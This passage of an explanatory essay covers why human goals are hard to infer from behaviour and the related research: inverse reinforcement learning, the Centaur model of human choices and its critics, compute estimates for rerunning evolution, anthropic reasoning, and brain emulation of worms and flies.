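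Owain Evans and colleagues therefore built particular biases into the planner, including hyperbolic discounting, and inferred the biases and the preferences together. Suppose the dieter chooses fruit when she orders a week ahead but switches to cake when the waiter arrives. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting can explain both choices with one stable set of rewards, in which the benefits of fruit are larger but come later. This explanation is much closer to common sense, but the researchers still had to decide beforehand that steep discounting is a flaw in her planning and not part of what she wants.

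Resource rationality treats many biases as the best that a limited brain could do in the surroundings it evolved for. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that inferring people's goals this way is extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes those goals are roughly what natural selection optimised for, which they are not.

People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable plan. Shared innate drives may supply some of these. For example, someone who likes cake and has tried to diet can easily understand another dieter. Nobody has written such assumptions out in full, but the theorem doesn't rule this out, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set would be enough.

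### Asking the dieter

If we ask her, she will say that she wants to lose weight, which is good evidence if she is sincere and knows her own mind. But talking is also behaviour, and the perfect planner might say the same thing because she wants to eat cake and also to be thought of as someone who is dieting. To take her word for it, we need the further assumption that people usually mean what they say.

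It is reasonable to rely on what people say they want, and their statements are much better than no evidence, but they are less stable than one might assume. Changing the order of the questions in a survey can change the answers. In an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which of two gambling choices was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. People also see biases more readily in others than in themselves. What a dieter says she wants on Sunday may therefore be no more final than what she orders on Tuesday.

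### Looking inside the brain

The theorem concerns behaviour alone, so evidence about how the brain produces the behaviour could help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her hand, but Bob is playing with great confidence. Alice matches his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have judged from his manner that he will win, and be trying to flatter him with a big victory. If we could see whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner, we could tell which explanation was right. But we would first have to know which activity in her brain represented the cards, and nobody knows that.

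In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) propose several ways to recover the brain's reward functions from neural and genetic data, so that engineers could give AI systems the desirable ones.

One approach would be to trace which parts of the brain send signals to the dopamine neurons of flies or mice. Researchers would also combine large genetic studies with measurements of many kinds of reward-related behaviour to find out how genes shape the rewards. This would need animals with widely varying preferences, probably from several species.

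Another is to calculate the reward from dopamine. If dopamine neurons signal the prediction error *δ*, the formula for it can be rearranged:

*r* = *δ* + *V*(now) − *γV*(next)

A monkey that gets the juice it expected shows an error of 0, and so does a monkey that expects nothing and gets nothing. The reward was 1 for the first monkey and 0 for the second, so researchers can't work out the reward from the error alone. They also have to measure the value function, which describes what each monkey expected. They have to allow for dopamine neurons that signal different things, and for signals that change with hunger and age. If Burke and colleagues are right that the standard formula misdescribes how mice learn, the subtraction could give the wrong answer.

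Mineault and colleagues also suggest combining brain recordings with inverse reinforcement learning. Most earlier studies inferred a reward function from behaviour and only afterwards compared it with brain activity. Using both kinds of data from the start would narrow down the possible reward functions, but inverse reinforcement learning has so far worked mainly on problems with few possible situations.

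Researchers have also trained artificial networks on different objectives to see which network comes to resemble the brain, with discouraging results. A network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting how English speakers' brains responded to podcasts. If networks with such different objectives match the brain equally well, we can't infer the brain's objective from the match.

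All these methods lack suitable data. Researchers understand the circuits for food fairly well, but know little about those for affection or parental care. Experiments on people mostly use tasks such as the Iowa gambling task, which reveal little about innate rewards. Mineault and colleagues want studies of more natural situations in which those rewards matter. Bacharach and colleagues have since traced part of the route by which hunger makes food more rewarding. The first method needs this kind of map, but theirs covers only one drive in one species.

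Even if researchers could work out a dieter's rewards completely from brain data, they may well find that her reward circuits follow a rule like "sugar, even when full", and she may wish they didn't. Mineault and colleagues would copy only some human rewards, leaving out aggression and the pursuit of power, for example. That is surely sensible, but they can't determine from brain data which rewards to leave out.

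### Centaur, a model of human choices

Another approach is to copy people's choices without identifying the objective behind them. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, did this on the largest scale so far with a model called Centaur. To build a dataset called Psych-101, they collected the records of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and wrote out each person's session as text. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model made by Meta, to predict what each person chose next. The training adjusted only a small set of added numbers, equal to 0.15% of the model's size, and took about five days on a single graphics processor.

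Binz and colleagues kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They also tried experiments that were not in Psych-101 at all. One was the two-step task with magic carpets in place of the usual spaceships, and another asked people to choose among three options when the closest experiments in the training data had two. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Their scores are averages of logarithms, which can be converted into the typical probability that each model gave to the choice a person actually made:

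| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Magic carpets | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None |

Centaur predicted choices better than the psychologists' models in all but one of the familiar experiments. The comparison favoured it somewhat, because those models used the same settings for everyone, whereas psychologists normally fit them to each person. Even so, no earlier model had predicted choices this well across so many tasks. Centaur's internal activity also predicted brain scans of people doing the two-step task better than Llama's did, although nobody had trained Centaur on brain data.

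### Prediction and explanation

Several critics object that a model can predict choices without explaining them. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human minds and behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a test of outputs alone would give the same score to a system that thinks and one that doesn't. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's point, because in both cases very different internal workings produce the same behaviour.

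In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur understood the experiments, using the four tasks on which it had done best. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always output the letter J, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models did. In two of the four tasks, it did so even when given only the list of earlier choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as how often people repeat themselves.

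The test with the letter J is weaker evidence against Centaur than it appears. Centaur was built to predict people's choices, and the text still showed people choosing other letters, so it could predict them better by ignoring the instruction to choose J. Centaur also performed best with the original instructions. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, thought that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof without refuting the approach.

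Later work supports a middle position. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and removed different parts of the text. When they left people's choices in but hid what people had seen and what results they got, the models lost about three quarters of what they had learned and did worse than chance, so earlier choices alone don't account for the models' success.

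Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion adjustable numbers predicted new people in familiar experiments as well as their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. Size mattered much more in eighteen unfamiliar experiments, where only three of the fourteen models did better than the best model not trained on human choices. Much of what the smaller models had learned was evidently specific to the experiments in Psych-101. Oh and Gobet accept that such models explain nothing about how people choose, but think they are useful for estimating how predictable people are, which shows psychologists how much their theories are missing.

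Binz and colleagues had already used Centaur in this way to find an explanation for people's choices, although Centaur itself doesn't explain them. In one experiment, people chose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, in which people took the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert had rated it positively. Binz and colleagues changed the rule to a weighted average of counting positive ratings and following the best expert, and it then fitted the choices as well as Centaur did.

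A harder test is to let the model make all the choices itself. Suppose somebody chooses the left option fifty times and then, when it stops giving rewards, the right option fifty times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices, but a model that used it to make its own choices would never switch. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur on a task of this kind, in which the better option changed halfway through. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs not at all. The original Llama, though worse at prediction, behaved more like the simple learning model used for comparison.

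On another task, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they find. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people on this task and explored in a similar way, but Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't respond to the number of turns as people do. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), however, describes data from recent versions of Centaur as often hard to tell from human data. The disagreement may be partly about what to measure, since a simulation can match people's average score while missing the effect the experiment was designed to show.

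Psych-101 also doesn't link the same person's choices across experiments, so Centaur could learn how people in general behave but not what stays the same about one person. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, had 591 people do several tasks each, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. It did slightly better than Centaur. The improvement depended on having that person's own earlier choices, so some tendencies carry over from task to task.

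### What an imitator copies

Imitating the dieter doesn't require knowing whether she is a perfect planner, a perfectly bad one or acting on reflex, because all three behave identically. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proved something similar for machines that learn from an expert. The method can do about as well as the expert by the expert's own standards without identifying those standards. This is a great advantage if the expert is good at the task, but an imitation of the dieter will order the cake even if that works against her goals.

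Real records of behaviour are also incomplete, so predicting a new choice can again depend on knowing the person's goal. Suppose a new pill takes away the craving for sugar. A woman who wants cake would turn it down, while one who wants to lose weight and keeps giving in to the craving might be delighted. Their past orders could be identical, so an imitator has to guess, perhaps from what other people did in similar cases. The choices in Psych-101 would be of limited help, since they come largely from experiments on learning and decision-making that could be written out as text, and mostly from people in rich Western countries. A model trained on them can reproduce many of the choices people make in a laboratory, including their mistakes, but it doesn't acquire the hunger or loneliness that would lead those people to choose differently the next day.

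## What it would take to rerun evolution in a computer

Natural selection produced human hunger and loneliness along with intelligence, starting from animals with very few neurons. An engineer who can't work out people's goals from their behaviour could try to repeat that process in software. Batali and Grundy did something similar on a tiny scale, evolving learners in worlds of sixteen states. The method doesn't require anyone to understand the brains it produces, but producing human-level ones would take an enormous amount of computation.

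### The evolutionary argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec has argued since 1976 that evolution shows artificial intelligence to be within reach, much as birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible before people built aeroplanes. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gives the argument two premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, without miracles.
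2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

It follows that people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), the researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examine the argument that human engineers can produce intelligence because evolution did. They point out that it assumes intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution to produce. It also assumes either that engineers can outdo blind search or that computers will become fast enough to repeat evolution's search.

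Engineers can plan ahead, which evolution by mutation cannot do. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that people achieved but that were hard for evolution to produce. If foresight reduces the effort a search takes, evolution's effort is an upper limit on what engineers need. But evolution had far more time and far larger populations, so confidence in engineers needs separate evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone with enough of that confidence wouldn't need the argument from evolution.

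Repeating the search on fast computers demands less ingenuity, and we can estimate how fast the computers would have to be.

### How much computation evolution used

Testing the candidates is usually the part of artificial evolution that takes the most computation. Testing a brain plausibly means simulating how it develops, learns and thinks, so Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than animals. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, they would have 10²⁴ in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million people, who together had less than a ten-millionth of those neurons.

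They then suppose that a computer simulates 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years of evolution, which is longer than nervous systems have existed. The number of operations required depends on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication.

| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron per second | Total for a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
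| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Many separate compartments per neuron | about 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer would need to perform 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second to rerun evolution in one year. Their inputs give the same upper figure, but the lower one should be about 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. At that rate, the fastest supercomputer would reach about 10³¹ after a century.

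Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a forecast for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy of when AI would transform the economy. Cotra assumes that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm. If 10²¹ such animals were alive at once and each performed about 10,000 operations per second, their nervous systems would perform 10²⁵ operations per second. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is about 10⁴¹ operations.

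Cotra's total is close to the lowest one in the table, which assumes a crude model of a neuron. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because nobody knows whether such a model would be good enough.

### The gap in 2026

Epoch AI, which keeps records of AI training, lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Some newer models probably took more, but their developers haven't published figures. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates about 10²⁷ operations for Anthropic's Mythos and for an OpenAI model called Spud. The table uses 10²⁷. Measuring from Grok 4 instead would add 0.3 orders of magnitude to each gap.

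| Estimate | Total operations | Gap in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end as published | 3 × 10³⁸ | 11.5 |
| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | 14 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end recalculated | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 14.5 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 24.5 |

The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, or 0.7 powers of ten. If that continued, they would reach Cotra's figure in 20 years. But training can't outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, reaching Cotra's figure would take 35 years.

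Even a 35-year wait would require computing power to keep growing exponentially, far beyond that of anything built so far. A 300-megawatt data centre full of recent chips can perform about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second at full speed. It would need about 8 trillion years to perform 10⁴¹ operations, over 500 times the age of the universe.

### Bodies and surroundings

Both estimates cover only nervous systems. A simulated worm also needs an environment to sense, and its movements must have effects. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, compares this to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its developers had to simulate the board as well as the player.

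Simulating a Go board takes almost no computation, but simulating a world might take a lot. Sempere estimates that the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second. If all the worms shared one such world, it would add a negligible amount to the 10²⁵ operations per second for their neurons. If each of the 10²¹ worms needed its own world of that quality, the total would rise from 10⁴¹ to about 5 × 10⁴⁸ operations. Cotra allows each worm's nervous system only 10,000 operations per second, so the surroundings would account for most of the computation if they took more than that per worm.

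Simulating every particle would be infeasible. Robots in the real world wouldn't need simulated physics, but they would have to live in real time, so Shulman and Bostrom estimate that important steps in their evolution might take millions of years.

Shulman and Bostrom expect that an artificial world that rewarded abstract reasoning and general problem-solving would be a better place to evolve intelligence than a faithful copy of nature. This shortcut makes sense for an engineer who wants only those abilities, but not for one who wants human motives. Affection and a liking for status presumably evolved among parents, allies and rivals, and selection for solving puzzles alone would have no particular tendency to favor them.

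The estimates may also start too late in evolution. Cotra mentions the precursors of neurons, and says simulating the DNA of the earliest animals might take more computation than simulating their few neurons. Eric Baum thought some developments useful for intelligence, including the way genomes are organised, came before nervous systems. A simulation that included them would have to start with microbes, and there are more than 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells alive today.

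### How engineers could do it more cheaply

Natural selection favors reproductive success, not intelligence itself. A more intelligent animal may need more food or take longer to grow up, and in a dangerous place it may die before it benefits from what it has learned. Much of evolution involved other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that have always been lethal also keep recurring. An engineer rerunning evolution in a computer could test for intelligence directly, starting with easy problems and making them harder.

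Cotra adds that natural populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need, since their size depended on food and space. Luck also made the results of each trial noisy. Shulman and Bostrom think avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by many powers of ten, but they can't say whether by 5, 10 or 25. A reduction of 5 powers of ten would leave Cotra's total a billion times larger than any training run, while a reduction of 25 would make it small enough for a laptop.

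Most modern AI systems learn by gradient methods rather than random mutation. These methods use calculus to work out how a small change in each of a network's connections would affect its score. In a network with a billion adjustable connections, testing changes one at a time would take a billion trials, but gradient methods get all billion answers with roughly the computation needed for a few trials. Natural selection gets much less information from each life, because an animal's number of offspring doesn't show which of its genes helped. The advantage of gradient methods is less than a billionfold in practice, since a population can test many mutations at once. Gradient methods also need a score that responds smoothly to small changes, unlike a count of grandchildren.

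AlphaStar, which learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II better than most people, shows that a single skill can be learned with far less computation than evolution's efficiency would suggest. Its training took about 10²³ operations. By Cotra's estimate, animals' nervous systems performed more than that every second, so if AlphaStar had learned only as efficiently as evolution, it should be about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. But AlphaStar learned only one game, and the same reduction in computation may not be possible for a general mind.

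### Was human intelligence a fluke?

All these figures are for running evolution once, which might not be enough to produce intelligence. Intelligence may evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in a million. In the second case, an engineer might have to simulate a million planets, adding six powers of ten to the computation required. Shulman and Bostrom consider an extreme case, one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make the project impossible.

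The evolution of intelligence on Earth doesn't show that intelligence is easy to evolve, because however rare intelligent observers are, all of them will find that evolution produced them. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because the evidence reaches us only if we exist to collect it. Shulman compares intelligence to sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find prey. We could exist on a planet without sonar, and would expect to if sonar were extremely hard to evolve, so finding it here is evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve.

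How much we can still infer depends on the rule we use to reason about our own existence. Suppose a fair coin determines how many people exist, each alone in a numbered room. Heads means ten people and tails means a thousand. You know this and wake up in one of the rooms.

According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if someone had picked you at random from all the people who exist. When you wake, you consider heads and tails equally likely. Then you learn that your room number is between 1 and 10. Everyone has a number that low if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred does if it landed tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails.

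The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence that many people exist. On waking, you consider tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Seeing the low number favors heads by the same factor, so you then consider heads and tails equally likely.

The two rules give very different answers about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Under self-sampling, the existence of intelligence on Earth is no evidence either way, since all evolved observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet. Under self-indication, theories on which intelligence is common get an enormous advantage, because they predict many more observers like us. Even if other evidence made the one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ theory a trillion trillion times as likely as its rival, someone using self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the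 theory is false.

Self-indication thus supports the evolutionary argument, but this support hardly depends on fossils or biology. It also implies that if there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that it does. Self-sampling also has a weakness: its answers depend on whom we count as possible observers. If you count only people who have learned that their room number is 10 or lower, seeing yours no longer favours heads. Philosophers haven't settled which rule is right, so it makes sense to look for evidence that would also count under self-sampling.

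### What octopuses and crows add

Observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own lineage, but not necessarily in others. If clever animals evolved several times independently, luck in our own lineage can't explain all of them.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The line that led to crows and ravens split from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. These cases are good evidence that evolution can get from a worm to a fairly clever animal without extraordinary luck.

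Other kinds of luck remain possible. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and perhaps also some obscure feature that made their brains easy to expand. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages and look very different, but all of them use a family of proteins that the common ancestor already had. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that can't develop into anything like ours, just as a chess program can't be developed into one that does science.

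The step from crow-level to human-level intelligence may have been the hard one, since humans are the only living species to have taken it. But we might be alone even if the step was easy, because the first species to take it may prevent others from doing so. Humans have become the dominant tool users and have driven many species to extinction.

### What the timing adds

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably remain habitable for about another 1.1 billion. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, it would be odd for it to have taken four fifths of the available time here. The physicist Brandon Carter argued from this that intelligence probably takes much longer to evolve than most planets stay habitable, and that it evolved in time on Earth by luck.

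The economist Robin Hanson used locks to explain what such luck would look like. In his example, people have one hour to open five locks in a row by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. Some locks take a few minutes on average, and one takes 100 hours. Among those who succeed, the 100-hour lock takes about as long as a lock that averages one hour would, because anyone who spent longer on it ran out of time. So the time a step took on Earth doesn't show how hard it was, though the time left over gives a clue to how many hard steps there were.

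Call a step hard if it would normally take longer than the planet has. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in time *t* is roughly proportional to *tⁿ*. Among planets where intelligence evolves before the time *T* runs out, the share where it has evolved by *t* is therefore:

(*t*/*T*)ⁿ

For Earth, *t*/*T* is 4.5/5.6, or about 0.8. With one hard step, about 80% of the successful planets would finish as early as Earth did. With seven steps the share is about 22%, and with twenty it is about 1%. Earth's timing is therefore consistent with a handful of hard steps but not with hundreds.

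Under the model, it is also unlikely that more than one hard step has happened since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, about six million years ago. Observers appear soon after the last hard step, so it would not be surprising if that step were this recent, but a second one in such a short time would be a remarkable coincidence.

The most important question for engineers is which evolutionary steps were hard. If they were the origin of life and the first multicellular bodies, the evolutionary argument still holds, because a computer needs neither. If the hard step was evolving a kind of neuron or brain that happened to scale up well, engineers might face the same difficulty. The calculation can't distinguish these cases. It also assumes that early developments never block later ones, but a poorly designed early nervous system could spread everywhere and prevent a better one from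 evolving.

### What other routes to AI have changed

Cotra never expected anyone to rerun evolution. She gave this anchor, her term for a comparison with biology, only a tenth of the weight in her forecast. She used it mainly as an upper limit, and thought there was about a 90% chance that 10⁴¹ operations or fewer would be enough with 2020 methods.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander finds that the evolution figure made little difference to Cotra's forecast. Keeping only the estimate based on human brain size, and on tasks lasting hours or days, gives nearly the same date. Her forecast of the 2050s now looks too late because the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, has been growing about 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold it implied.

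Moravec and Chalmers used evolution to argue that machines could match human intelligence. Machines that already do much of the same intellectual work are more direct evidence. Training them took about a hundred-trillionth of the computation Cotra estimated for evolution, so engineers did not have to match evolution's effort to produce these abilities.

Large language models learned from text that people wrote, so their training began with the products of brains that had already evolved. A simulation that starts with worms has no such text, so the abilities of these models don't show that a blind search would have taken little computation. The evolutionary argument still matters for any human ability that training on human data fails to produce, because evolution produced that ability and so it must be physically possible. To reproduce it, engineers would need either a better method than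 selection or far more computation than they have now.

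## Copying a brain neuron by neuron

Every living human brain already contains the results of evolution's search, so an engineer could try to copy one instead of repeating the search. Whole brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain's activity from a detailed scan of it. A good enough copy would look for food, miss its friends and care what colleagues thought of its work, even if nobody knew how neurons produce those drives. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* mentions further hopes that emulations could supply trusted human thinking in large quantities, or a "ground-truth" for human values.

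*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could write convincing new entries, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either recall the event or report that it had no such memory. Centaur, which learned from records of people's choices, is a simulation in this sense.

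### From tissue to software

The usual plan is to start with a dead brain and treat the tissue with fixative chemicals. These preserve its structure, sometimes with distortions, but end all activity, so researchers also need recordings made while the animal was alive. Datasets with both the wiring and the activity of the same individual are very rare.

Next, researchers cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The pictures show synapses clearly but reveal very little about the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how easily a neuron fires. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve the synapses, and it can also label particular proteins.

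Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. If the software loses track of a thin branch, the copy lacks every synapse beyond that point. If it merges two neurons, the copy has connections that the brain did not have.

The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. To make it run, researchers have to give each neuron and synapse properties that the pictures mostly don't show. Many models use "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons. At each step, such a neuron keeps part of its voltage and adds whatever input has arrived:

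new voltage = (fraction kept) × (old voltage) + input

When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Suppose two neurons have identical wiring, a threshold of 10, and an input of 4 at every step. A neuron that keeps 0.9 of its voltage from one step to the next goes from 4 to 7.6 to 10.84 and fires on the third step. One that keeps only 0.5 goes from 4 to 6 to 7, never gets past 8, and so never fires.

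Recordings can help set such numbers, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that several sets of numbers often fit the same recording. Activating chosen neurons and measuring the effects narrows the possibilities more than recording alone.

Finally, the simulated brain needs a body, or at least something to sense and move. The modellers have to decide how strongly a touch on the leg should excite each sensory neuron and how far each motor signal should bend a joint. These choices can ruin the behaviour of an accurate brain model or hide the faults of a bad one.

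### Forty years with a worm's wiring

John White and colleagues published the first connectome in 1986, after about 15 years of work. They pieced it together from several *C. elegans* worms. The worm has only 302 neurons, yet nobody has reproduced its full range of behaviour in software.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, simulates the neurons, muscles and body of the worm C. elegans. Its developers compare the simulated movements with videos of real worms, and the simulated activity with recordings. The simulated worm can crawl, but it can't yet follow a scent, find a comfortable temperature or learn. In the version described in 2018, signals passed from the neurons to the body but not back again. The developers had measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels, and used data from other species for the rest. A later model, BAAIWorm (2024), connected the senses, brain,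 body and surroundings in a loop, and reproduced the worm's zigzag path.

A shortage of neural recordings, rather than of computing power, holds these projects back. Researchers have yet to record 90% of a worm's neurons at once. In one of the larger efforts, they recorded about 150 neurons in the head, less than twice a second, in 16-minute sessions.

The wiring map also doesn't reliably predict how signals travel. Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how the signals spread, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't follow the paths the map suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. *C. elegans* has more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that neurons use as signals. Some take effect within seconds and others over hours.

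### The fly that grooms itself

An adult fruit fly's brain has about 460 times as many neurons as the whole worm. In 2024 researchers published the complete connectome of a female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and roughly 50 million synaptic connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, using software to infer from microscope images which synapses excite and which inhibit. Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated the neurons that control feeding, and stimulating touch neurons in the antennae activated those that control grooming.

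Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload* reports that this model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. The model had no body, though, so its only "behaviour" was activity in neurons that would normally cause movement. *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* describes a check in which the researchers shuffled the synapse strengths, and concludes that the fly's anatomy alone constrains the model's activity a good deal.

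In March 2026 Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, connected this brain model to a simulated body. In the company's video, a fly follows taste cues towards virtual banana, stops to brush dust off its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. According to Human Progress, the emulated brain's own circuits drove these behaviours. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes more modest claims.

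Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts what the body touches and tastes into activity in the matching sensory neurons, updates the brain, and reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Two types control turning, one controls forward speed, and one controls feeding. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons. The commands go to separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, that move the legs. The Eon team compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The team chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron's firing affects the body. It also simulated vision, but calls the resulting activity "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

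The brain model helped determine when the simulated fly turned, groomed or ate, while the controllers produced its walking movements. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) rates the fly's behaviour as 91% accurate, but Eon's technical account contains no such figure and no systematic comparison with living flies. The Nexithon report also says that Eon didn't train a model on fly behaviour, which is true of the brain model but not of the controllers.

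### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) tested how much lifelike movement proves by using the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with no legs, to control a simulated fly. They randomly connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They then used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs, rewarding it for matching the movements of real flies.

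The fly walked realistically, with natural joint angles and well-coordinated legs. Brunton and colleagues call the result biologically meaningless. All the learning took place in the added network, and they argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain.

This means that the natural gait of Eon's fly is no evidence for its brain model. It doesn't show that Eon's fly is meaningless too, because Eon used a fly's wiring for a fly's body and connected the two through neurons that earlier experiments had linked to turning, walking and feeding. A better test of the model would be to shuffle the connections in the embodied fly and see whether it still stops to groom when dust lands on it and still eats when it tastes sugar.

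A newer map could replace some of Eon's improvised links between brain and body. In September 2026 a team from Google Research, the Janelia research campus and Cambridge published the connectome of a male fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. Nexithon Technologies reports that the map has 166,700 neurons and 124.2 million synaptic connections, and took an estimated 44 person-years to proofread, but only 40.1% of the connections have a proofread neuron at both ends. Within days, hobbyists had connected the network to Minecraft and Doom. Their projects show how easy the data are to use, but the digital sphinx is a reason not to conclude much about flies from them.

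### A cubic millimetre of mouse

The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. It holds about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a fly's brain, and 523 million synapses, but it is about 0.2% of the mouse's brain. People have proofread only a small fraction of the reconstructed neurons.

The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (November 2025) announced a simulation of the mouse cortex on a supercomputer, for use in "virtual experiments". No synapse-level map of a whole mouse cortex exists, so the wiring could not be a copy of any one mouse's. Simulations like this show that computers can handle networks of that size. Researchers can use them to study how activity might spread, but the simulations do not reproduce a mouse's behaviour.

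Another group modelled the mouse's visual cortex without starting from its wiring. *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) describes an artificial network trained on large recordings of neurons. The network then predicted how those neurons would respond to new images. It produced no behaviour, and the researchers judged it by how well it predicted neural activity. They also compared the cell types and connections they inferred from it with electron microscope images.

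### Why the gaps matter most for drives

The fly simulations have so far worked best for feeding and grooming, which depend on fairly direct routes from sensory neurons to motor neurons. A map of synapses is well suited to finding such routes. But a drive changes how an animal responds to the same sensation at different times, and much of that change involves processes the map doesn't record.

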